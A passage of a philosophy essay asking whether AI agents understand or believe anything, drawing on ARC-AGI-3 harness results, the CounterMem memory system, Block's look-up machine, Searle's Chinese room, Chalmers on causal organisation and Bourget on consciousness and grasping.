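A successful party may not be enough even for belief, because Stalnaker's theory is about what an agent would do in many circumstances and the party covers only a few. A stored sentence affects an action only if the agent retrieves it and the model then acts on it. Models sometimes fail to act on a correct statement they have just written. An agent that has stored "bed 3 floods easily" might therefore avoid overwatering the bed on Monday but soak it on Wednesday because someone worded the task differently.

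People forget things and act out of character too, so occasional lapses don't show that language agents have no beliefs. But because of these lapses, we can't find out what an agent believes by reading its files. An engineer would have to reword the sentence about bed 3, or put it among a hundred others, and check that the watering stayed the same. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model alone has desires stable enough to make it an agent. The harness adds some stability by giving the model the same goal at every step, but the model still determines how much that goal influences each step.

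One could also object that the designers, not the agent, connected the sentences to the behaviour. Smallville's programmers decided which file holds the goals and when the model reads it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a related worry about marionettes, which can behave in very complicated ways without believing anything. They suggest this is because we explain each of a marionette's movements by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. For the same reason, they deny that companies have beliefs. For example, when Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers while thinking about what Microsoft is doing.

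By this standard, the party planner is not its programmers' puppet, because they had no thoughts about whom it should invite. They built a general link between goals and plans, and evolution presumably built similar links into us. The objection is much stronger when designers build in knowledge of a particular task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a handmade harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Much of the understanding behind the first score probably belonged to the people who made the harness.

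The agent may also be a puppet of the language model inside it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who works out what each of her characters would do, given the character's beliefs and desires, and they deny that the characters really believe anything. The language model in Smallville does something similar when it reads a biography and writes what that person would do next. If the model has beliefs about the party planner's actions, the planner looks like a character in a novel. A defender can reply that the model is part of the planner, and that only the thoughts of other entities would make the planner a puppet, but this reply depends on what we count as the agent.

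### Which system is supposed to understand?

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone might claim that a system understands:

- A *base system* is a general technique, such as the transformer, before anyone has trained a particular network.
- A *trained system* is a particular model with fixed weights.
- An *embedded system* is a trained model with access to resources that it uses while it runs, such as the internet or a person's instructions.
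- A *distributed system* is the model and its resources taken as one unit. Its understanding need not be located in any one part.

They compare an embedded system to a graduate who can use pencil and paper, and a distributed system to the scientific community. The two kinds of system can consist of the same parts, but calling a system embedded means the model understands with some help, while calling it distributed means the whole system understands. The defender of the party planner needs the planner to be a distributed system, with the language model as one of its parts.

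The distinction helps interpret a result from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

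The *standard* harness is the same for every company's models. It carries the notes that the model chooses to keep from one move to the next. The *provider adapter* harness uses OpenAI's own way of managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table gives the percentage scores for every setting.

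| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

More reasoning helped mainly with the standard harness and made almost no difference with the other one. One explanation is that the standard harness made the model work out much of the game again at every move. OpenAI had complained of this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores,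 and the standard harness may have changed by September, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra also support this explanation.

What the scores show about understanding depends on which domain is meant, as well as which system. Suppose the domain is one particular game. The games are meant to be new to the model, so its weights should contain no information about what this game's controls do. Whatever the agent learns about them is in its notes and preserved reasoning. The trained model alone therefore doesn't understand the game in either condition, and only the embedded and distributed systems could.

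Suppose instead that the domain is working out unfamiliar games in general. Astra's ability to do this comes mainly from its weights, which were the same in both conditions, so the trained model can't have understood more in one than in the other. The score of 62.7 per cent probably underestimates this ability, because the model lost its reasoning between moves and the score also depends on how well its notes made up for that. The humans in the baseline kept their memories between moves, so the provider adapter gives the closer comparison with them. ARC Prize uses the standard harness for a different purpose, to compare models on equal terms.

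TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard one by 34 points. That is a good reason not to attribute the 99.9 per cent score to the model alone. But nothing in the descriptions of OpenAI's harness suggests that it contains information about the games, as the handmade harness for Opus 4.6 did, and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored far below 99.9 per cent after the same kind of change. OpenAI's harness let Astra use what it had worked out, which in Queloz and Beckmann's terms improved Astra's hold more than its depth.

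Astra's notes give some idea of what it had worked out. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the controls and the order of planned changes. In a separate test, where it could run code, it wrote its own programs for a maze game with guards. The first was for finding a route, and later ones dealt with combat and moving guards. Another compared its predictions with what happened, which is the kind of check needed in the greenhouse with the clogged drain. With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, so it can't have solved most of them by trying everything.

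This is fairly strong evidence that the whole system understood many of the games, in the sense that it found out how they worked and used that knowledge to reach its goals. The games are much simpler than a greenhouse, since the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A stronger test would be to change one rule in Astra's notes during a game and see whether its moves changed to match.

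### Lessons from actions not taken

Astra kept its notes for the length of one game. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) presents a memory that carries lessons from one task to another. Most agent memories record only what the agent did and what happened. After a failure, CounterMem also determines what would have happened if the agent had acted slightly differently.

Suppose an agent has to search a database for people aged at least 18, and wrongly searches for ages above 18. CounterMem proposes up to four small changes to the search, runs each from a copy of the original situation, and measures the improvement:

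$$\Delta(a') = U(H(s, a')) - U(H(s, a))$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the failed action, *a′* is the changed one, *H* is the outcome that an automatic checker reports, and *U* scores that outcome from 0 to 1. If searching for "18 or above" scores higher, CounterMem can store both versions, their results and a condition that limits the correction to requests that include the boundary value. On later tasks, a small trained network gives the language model, whose weights never change, either one stored lesson or none.

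This is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, but the agent doesn't need a causal model to answer it. Copying the situation keeps the background facts the same, so the agent doesn't have to infer them, and running the changed action replaces calculating its outcome. The method therefore works only where software can reset the situation and check the result, which rules out physical systems such as a greenhouse.

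Pu and colleagues tested CounterMem on 12 sets of tasks in mathematics, programming and related fields, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. They added it to ReAct, an agent that acts and responds to feedback from its tools, and to Reflexion, which also writes comments on its failed attempts. Both agents improved on all 12 sets, by an average of 12.6 points. The researchers then removed or disrupted parts of the system. The table shows the gain over an agent without CounterMem, in points, averaged over four fields.

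| Version | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | +18.5 | +8.2 |
| Stores suggestions without checking them | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Checks alternatives but stores nothing | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Offers stored lessons at random | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Swaps lessons between situations | −1.1 | −0.9 |

So a correct lesson helps very little unless the agent uses it in the right situation. The researchers tested this more directly with tasks that look familiar but require a different answer, such as a request for people *strictly above* 18. Agents with CounterMem solved 49.8 per cent of these, compared with 36.4 per cent for agents with ReasoningBank, a memory that stores general strategies. CounterMem made things worse in 11.8 per cent of cases, and ReasoningBank in 27.6 per cent. When the researchers deleted the stored conditions from CounterMem, it made things worse in 34.2 per cent of cases.

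An agent that stores the conditions along with a correction has part of the reason why the correction was right, rather than just a fact about one request, such as "use 18 or above". This is a limited step towards the understanding that Hills and Woodward describe. The agents still failed half of the look-alike tasks, and their success fell from 67.4 per cent on new tasks in a familiar setting to 52.6 per cent in a new setting. The system also offers only one lesson at a time, so the agent can't combine lessons in the way Stich expected beliefs to combine.

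### Finding the weak part of the loop

A success rate doesn't show which part of an agent worked or failed. Upreti and colleagues propose five measurements, which they together call *agentic cognitive depth*. Each is a score from 0 to 1 that compares an agent's behaviour before and after someone changes its task or resources.

| Criterion | Part of the agent | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Control of the loop | Change a relevant detail of the request, then an irrelevant one |
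| Temporal continuity | Memory | Add a fact that contradicts a later one, and see whether the agent notices |
| Multimodal coordination | Tools and kinds of input | Remove them, and compare the full set with each one alone |
| Adaptive interaction | Planning | Insert different kinds of error into a tool's results |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Missing from most agents | Set an impossible task |

An agent passes the test of coordination only if it does better with two sources of information than with either one alone. Suppose a greenhouse agent waters correctly on 70 days out of 100 with only the soil sensor, and on 60 with only the weather forecast. If it manages 70 with both, it fails the test, because it gains nothing from combining them. Reaching 85 would show that it combines the two sources. The test measures one kind of integration without looking inside the agent.

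Upreti and colleagues don't add the five scores together, because two agents with the same success rate may fail for different reasons. They predict that agents with different profiles will fail in different ways in use, but they leave the experiments to later research. They also say that their criteria don't settle whether an agent understands. The scores depend only on behaviour, so Block's look-up machine could pass all five tests. They are also averages over a set of tasks, so an agent that is very good at booking flights but very bad at tasks involving soil could get a respectable profile. Anyone using the scores as evidence of understanding would have to measure them separately for each domain.

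### Must an agent act on a domain to understand it?

Some people think the loop matters mainly because it lets a model act. If Bickhard is right to tie knowledge to successful interaction, a model that only reads and writes lacks something no amount of text could replace.

Acting helps an agent to learn. Astra, for example, could find out what the controls did only by using them. But an agent can also learn from interventions that others make. Geologists understand volcanoes they cannot start or stop, partly because they know what happens when other people heat and squeeze rocks. An agent can also keep its understanding after it loses the ability to act. If the valves in the connected greenhouse rusted shut overnight, the system would still know what opening them would do.

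Pure mathematics is a harder case for the claim that understanding a domain requires acting on it. Nobody can act on the subject matter of mathematics, for instance by making 7 divisible by 3 to see what changes, yet mathematicians understand prime numbers.

Language models also do well in mathematics without doing equally well at interactive tasks. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, but the same model scored only 7.8 per cent on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model understands the mathematics, and Sol's low score on the games was partly due to the harness. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a system needs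 skill in exploring an environment before it can do serious mathematics.

Someone who thinks action is necessary could reply that mathematicians do act when they draw diagrams, try special cases and test steps of a proof. CounterMem's agents did something similar in their mathematics tasks, where a program called Lean checked their proofs, and the ReAct agent's score rose from 29.8 to 57.5. But changing a step in a proof doesn't change the numbers the proof is about. The result shows that trying things and getting feedback helps a system find proofs, but not that a system must do this to understand one.

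What understanding mathematics does seem to require is the ability to answer what-if questions. Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. Someone who understands why should be able to work out whether this would still be true in a different number system. If we allow numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, it isn't:

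$$6 = 2 \times 3 = (1 + \sqrt{-5})(1 - \sqrt{-5})$$

None of these four factors can be broken down further, so 6 has two different factorisations. To see this, a mathematician has to imagine different conditions and work out what follows. If that also counts as an action, then a model could act just by reasoning in text, without tools or an environment to explore.

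## Would the right causal organisation suffice, or is consciousness needed too?

A language model that works out a what-if question about prime numbers is a program running on a computer. Some philosophers think running a program could never be enough for understanding, whatever the program does. Others think it would be enough for the system's parts to affect one another in the right way, which is to say, for the system to have the right *causal organisation*. A system's causal organisation is different from its causal model of the domain, which can be perfect even if nothing else in the system uses it.

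### Block's look-up machine

The machine that works entirely by look-up comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block used it to attack the idea that intelligence, in the sense of being able to think at all, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

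1. A judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

Whatever the judge types, the machine can answer as sensibly as Aunt Bertha would, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, two systems could behave alike in every possible conversation even though only one of them thinks.

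Nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to be right about merely possible machines too. This seems fair against a definition, though it gives us no reason to suspect that any real chatbot works entirely by look-up.

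The machine is unintelligent because its processing is too simple. Its programmers did all the thinking, and Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But that history doesn't explain its lack of intelligence, because Block says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would be, except that it needn't resemble ours, since Martians with a very different psychology could still be intelligent.

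Suppose the judge tells the machine that patients with preeclampsia go to ward 6, then describes such a patient. The machine names the right ward because its programmers foresaw this conversation and stored the reply. If an engineer changes the ward number in that reply, all the other replies stay the same, because no single state about ward 6 affects them all.

Block's example shows that the wrong organisation can rule out intelligence even when the behaviour is perfect, but not that the right organisation would be enough.

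### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no program is enough for understanding. One of his targets was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer "no", although the story doesn't include this. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" claimed that the program literally understood the story.

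Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. In time, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

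This conclusion goes much further than Block's. Block rejects one very simple kind of processing, while Searle says the rule book could contain any program. In a footnote, Block holds that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols would be intelligent. He thinks the unintelligent ones are those whose states don't cause one another the way our mental states do.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers people to be machines. He holds that we understand because our brains have certain causal powers, and that an artificial system would need equivalent powers. A different chemistry might provide them, as it might in Martians. But he thinks a program can't provide them, just as a computer simulation of lactation can't produce milk.

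### Who fails to understand Chinese?

The best-known objection, the *systems reply*, is that even though the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system may. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and his notes.

Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and since he would still understand no Chinese, neither would the system. This follows only if no part of a person can understand something that the person doesn't, a premise his opponents reject. We have seen that a person's visual system can measure differences between her retinal images although she has no beliefs about them. Measuring isn't understanding, so this doesn't refute the premise, but it means Searle has to defend it.

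Searle also argues that the English-speaking part of the man in the Chinese room knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. But his opponents needn't accept this description, since the dispute is about what the Chinese part knows.

The systems reply also needs a disputed premise, that running the right program is enough for *something* to understand. Searle complains that its supporters offer no reason for this except that the answers are good. Block's machine shows that good answers alone are not enough reason, so supporters have to appeal to how the system produces its answers.

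We can test part of the dispute with Stich's idea of inferential integration. Suppose someone hands the man a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. He writes a suitable reply in Chinese and stays in his chair. The note's content hasn't combined with his belief that fires are dangerous or his wish to stay alive, so by Stich's test it doesn't belong to him. This supports Searle's claim that the *man* doesn't understand, without relying on our intuitions about the story. But the program might combine the note with everything else that people have told it in Chinese. Then there could be a second agent in the same body, and the man's ignorance wouldn't show that this agent doesn't understand.

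The *robot reply* proposes connecting the computer to the world by putting it in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols for hamburgers respond to real hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to a thing because of causal links between them.

Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that shuffling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of his Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. He again infers that the whole robot lacks understanding because the man inside lacks it. On a causal theory of reference, the links to the camera and arms give the robot's symbols content whether or not the man knows about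 them. But such links can't be enough for understanding, because the display-only greenhouse has a working sensor too.

### Why an organisation includes what would have happened

Searle says that formal symbols have no causal powers except to produce the next stage of the program when it runs. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), David Chalmers agrees that an abstract program does nothing by itself. But a computer running one is a physical system whose parts affect one another in a definite pattern. He argues that the right pattern of causes and effects is enough for having a mind.

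For this to work, there has to be a fact about which programs a physical system runs. Searle had denied this, and claimed in 1990 that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar if we interpreted its states suitably. Chalmers answers with a definition. Take a rule that leads from state *S* and input *I* to a new state *S′* and output *O′*. A physical system follows the rule only if there is a mapping *f* from its physical states, inputs and outputs to the program's, such that

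$$f(s)=S \ \text{ and } \ f(i)=I \;\Rightarrow\; f(s')=S' \ \text{ and } \ f(o')=O'$$

where *s* and *i* are the physical state and input, and they reliably *cause* the new state *s′* and output *o′*. The system has to meet this condition for every rule in the program, including rules that never apply on a given day.

For example, a greenhouse controller might have one part that registers whether the soil is wet (*m* = 1) or dry (*m* = 0) and another that registers whether the forecast is hot (*h* = 1) or cool (*h* = 0). It opens the valve (*v* = 1) only if the soil is dry and the forecast is hot:

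$$v = h\,(1-m)$$

On a hot, dry Monday, the controller opens the valve at noon. A simple timer could do the same, and if we labelled its state just before noon "dry and hot", the label would fit everything that happened that day. But the controller's rule covers four combinations of soil and forecast, and only one of them occurred on Monday. If the soil had been wet, the controller would have left the valve shut, while the timer would still have opened it.

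This also rules out the wall. Chalmers considers a program with 1,000 parts, each of which can take 10 values, giving 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states. To implement it, a system must be disposed to move from every one of those states to the correct next state. A wall has almost no chance of meeting all these conditions.

Chalmers requires the program's parts to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. He notes that for any finite system of interacting parts, we can describe another with the same inputs and outputs whose states have no parts. Block's machine is similar. It would still have said the right thing if the judge had typed something else, so it passes every test of what the whole system would do. It differs from Aunt Bertha in how its parts would affect one another.

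### Is understanding more like milk or more like addition?

Chalmers claims that mentality is an *organisational invariant*, meaning that it stays the same whatever the parts are made of, as long as they interact in the same pattern. He does not think this is true of digestion, since a computer could run whatever program a stomach runs without digesting anything.

Searle rejects this premise. He thinks intentionality (being about something) is a biological phenomenon like lactation. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, also thinks a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't have that structure just by computing. He links this to feeling, which he treats as part of cognition.

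Whether understanding is more like milk or addition depends on what we mean by understanding. Nothing counts as milk unless it contains the right ingredients, but a computer that adds 36 and 59 has really added them, even though it has no brain cells. Most of the accounts of understanding we have looked at concern what an agent can work out, explain and achieve with what it represents, and none of these mentions an ingredient. If one of them is right, understanding is more like addition, and Chalmers's premise is plausible for understanding even if it is false for experience. Searle can still object that a computer's states are about something only because people interpret them that way. But that is an objection to the computer's having content at all, and the theories of content in the first section were designed to answer it.

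### Which organisation would be enough?

Chalmers holds that only certain kinds of causal organisation suffice for a mind. Every physical system runs at least a trivial program. The display-only greenhouse has a definite causal organisation, including facts about what its parts would do in other circumstances, but it doesn't use the soil moisture to decide anything.

Complexity isn't enough either. A doctor and a tax lawyer have brains with much the same general plan, but only the doctor understands preeclampsia. She has a more specific organisation that the lawyer lacks, in which her information about blood pressure, symptoms and drugs affects her diagnoses, predictions and choice of treatment. So anyone who thinks organisation is enough for understanding a domain should require an organisation that integrates the system's knowledge of that domain and uses it.

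This organisation may not determine what the understanding is about, since swapping two soil sensors changes which bed a state tracks without changing how the system's parts interact. An agent therefore needs both states with the right content and an organisation that makes that content available. The robot reply concerns the content, and Chalmers's proposal mainly concerns the organisation.

Block describes a harder case, in which a robot contains a computer with a complete description of your psychology. When someone asks the robot a question, the computer deduces from the description what you would say, and the robot says it. Block doubts that the robot thinks, because it works with descriptions of thoughts and may have no thoughts itself. By Chalmers's definition, whether the robot has your causal organisation depends on how the computer does the deduction. It does if the computer has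 a state that stands for each of yours and these states cause one another as yours do, but it may not if the computer uses some mathematical shortcut. Block says his argument is incomplete, and our reactions to such cases are not very reliable. William Lycan pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a brain, you wouldn't see anything that looked like thinking either.

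### Does grasping require experience?

Someone could accept all this and still say that a system with the right organisation lacks something people have when they understand. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, thinks the missing element is conscious experience.

He begins with Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the risks. When a colleague who also smokes develops lung cancer, Jane quits. The news gave her no reason to change her estimate of the danger, so Bourget says that she came to *grasp* something she already believed. He gives several similar examples:

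- Many people know that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but grasp this better when they picture a basketball next to an apple seed.
- A student has checked every step of a proof and has heard from someone she trusts that it works. Only after going through it many times does she see how the conclusion follows.
- Mary, in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. She grasps what it is for a tomato to be red only when she sees something red.

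Knut Nordby was a real person in a position like Mary's. He saw no colours at all, and though he had studied the physics and physiology of colour thoroughly, he wrote that none of this could help him understand the true nature of colours.

Bourget compares two explanations of what it is to grasp a fact. Under the *inferential theory*, to grasp a fact is to be able to reason with it in certain ways. He prefers the *phenomenal theory*, which explains grasping by conscious experience. He thinks people still grasp things when they are asleep because they are disposed to have the right experiences when they need them. If he is right and understanding requires grasping, a system that can't have experiences doesn't understand anything.

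Bourget's examples don't clearly favour his theory. He observes that people who grasp a fact also get better at reasoning and making decisions with it. Jane's experience changed, but so did what she did with her knowledge. A defender of the inferential theory can say that she already had the knowledge and that her colleague's illness led her to act on it. A student who sees how a proof works should likewise be able to say which step would fail if we dropped an assumption. If she couldn't, we would doubt that she understood the proof, however clear it seemed to her. Mary is a better example for Bourget, because it is hard to say what new inference she can make about tomatoes.

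Large numbers make it hard to use his theory as a general account of understanding. He thinks we hardly grasp them. For instance, most people can see at a glance that 7 × 100 = 700, but not that 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, which is the same calculation in binary. He concludes that we mostly grasp the numerals and the rules for using them, not the numbers. By this standard, an astronomer barely grasps that the Sun's volume is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. Yet she may understand the Sun very well. Either she can do so without grasping some of the central facts about it, or people understand much less science than we thought.

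Bourget draws on philosophers such as Galen Strawson, Charles Siewert and David Pitt, who hold that consciousness is central to thought. Many who hold this view accept *cognitive phenomenology*, the idea that thinking has its own experiential character, beyond any accompanying images or inner speech. A Chinese speaker who reads Searle's story has an experience that the man in the room lacks, and Chen and colleagues suggest this may be partly why we say only she understands. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney agrees with Bourget that grasping is phenomenal, and describes it as matching what an experience presents with what a thought represents.

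Block, however, argues in a more recent essay that thinking, reasoning, remembering and deciding can all happen unconsciously. If a mathematician can solve a problem unconsciously, it is hard to see why she must be conscious of everything she understands. A defender of cognitive phenomenology could reply that she understands the solution only when she becomes conscious of it.

### The feeling of understanding

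Experience is also a poor guide to understanding. The people in Keil's studies felt that they knew how a bicycle works and were wrong. People can also understand something without feeling that they do. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, suggests that we might one day have a scientific theory of consciousness and still find consciousness mysterious, because the theory doesn't give us a satisfying sense of understanding.

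This evidence counts against the view that understanding is a feeling of having understood, but it doesn't refute Bourget. He can say that Keil's subjects felt confident without ever having the workings of a bicycle clearly in mind. But his theory then becomes difficult to test because, as Chen and colleagues point out, there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

They also suggest that experience may be a *cause* of understanding without being part of it. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is may be right that nobody can form an adequate idea of love without having felt it. But the understanding could consist in the resulting idea rather than the feeling that produced it. A language model learns about love from the writing of people who have felt it. If that writing contains enough information, the model might form a similar representation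 without having had the experience. Nordby's case suggests that writing about colour, at least, might not contain enough.

Conscious experience seems to matter much more for understanding some domains than others. Understanding root rot does not require knowing what it is like to be a plant that has it. An unconscious system might understand soil drainage even if no such system could fully understand love or the look of red.

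### Does biology matter?

More recent writers have tried to identify which features of living things computers lack. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our being living organisms, whose brains continually regulate their bodies. Evan Thompson, a philosopher in the enactivist tradition, connects life with cognition more generally. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things in its surroundings can be good or bad for it, and he thinks this is how they come to have meaning.

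Seth's argument bears on understanding only if understanding requires consciousness, so it depends on Bourget's premise or one like it. Thompson's view is a more direct challenge, because a greenhouse controller has nothing at stake when the tomatoes die. But having something at stake seems to explain why an agent cares about a domain, not how well it understands it. A hired consultant who doesn't care about the tomatoes can still work out why they died. Thompson could reply that she is alive and cares about other things, and that otherwise she would have no thoughts at all. The objection would then again be about whether machines can have states with content.

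Searle allows that Martians might have the right causal powers, and says that this is an empirical question. We could study how the Martians behave and process information, but he refuses to accept these kinds of evidence for a program. He could rightly reply that evidence of understanding is not the same as understanding. But to exclude computers while allowing that Martians might understand, he needs to say which powers of the brain matter and why a computer can't have them.

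### Understanding without consciousness

Searle ties understanding closely to consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his opponents could hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness. They could also hold that a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any human language.

If a system can understand something without being conscious, finding that it understands would not by itself show that it is conscious. The tests we have discussed measure whether a system combines, applies and corrects what it knows. We would need a theory connecting these abilities to consciousness before we could infer consciousness from a good result. Global workspace theory is one candidate, and anyone who accepts it may treat evidence of integration as evidence of consciousness too, while Seth would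 not. If Bourget is right, anything that truly grasps a fact must be able to have experiences, so no test of what a system can do would be enough to show that it grasps anything.

The same goes for *moral status*, which a being has if we ought to take account of its interests for its own sake. Understanding preeclampsia doesn't give a system any interests. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes one important view, that we harm a being by frustrating its desires, although the being may also have to be conscious to be harmed. A system could understand disease very well without having desires or experiences. A newborn baby understands almost nothing, but we still think it matters a great deal whether she is in pain.
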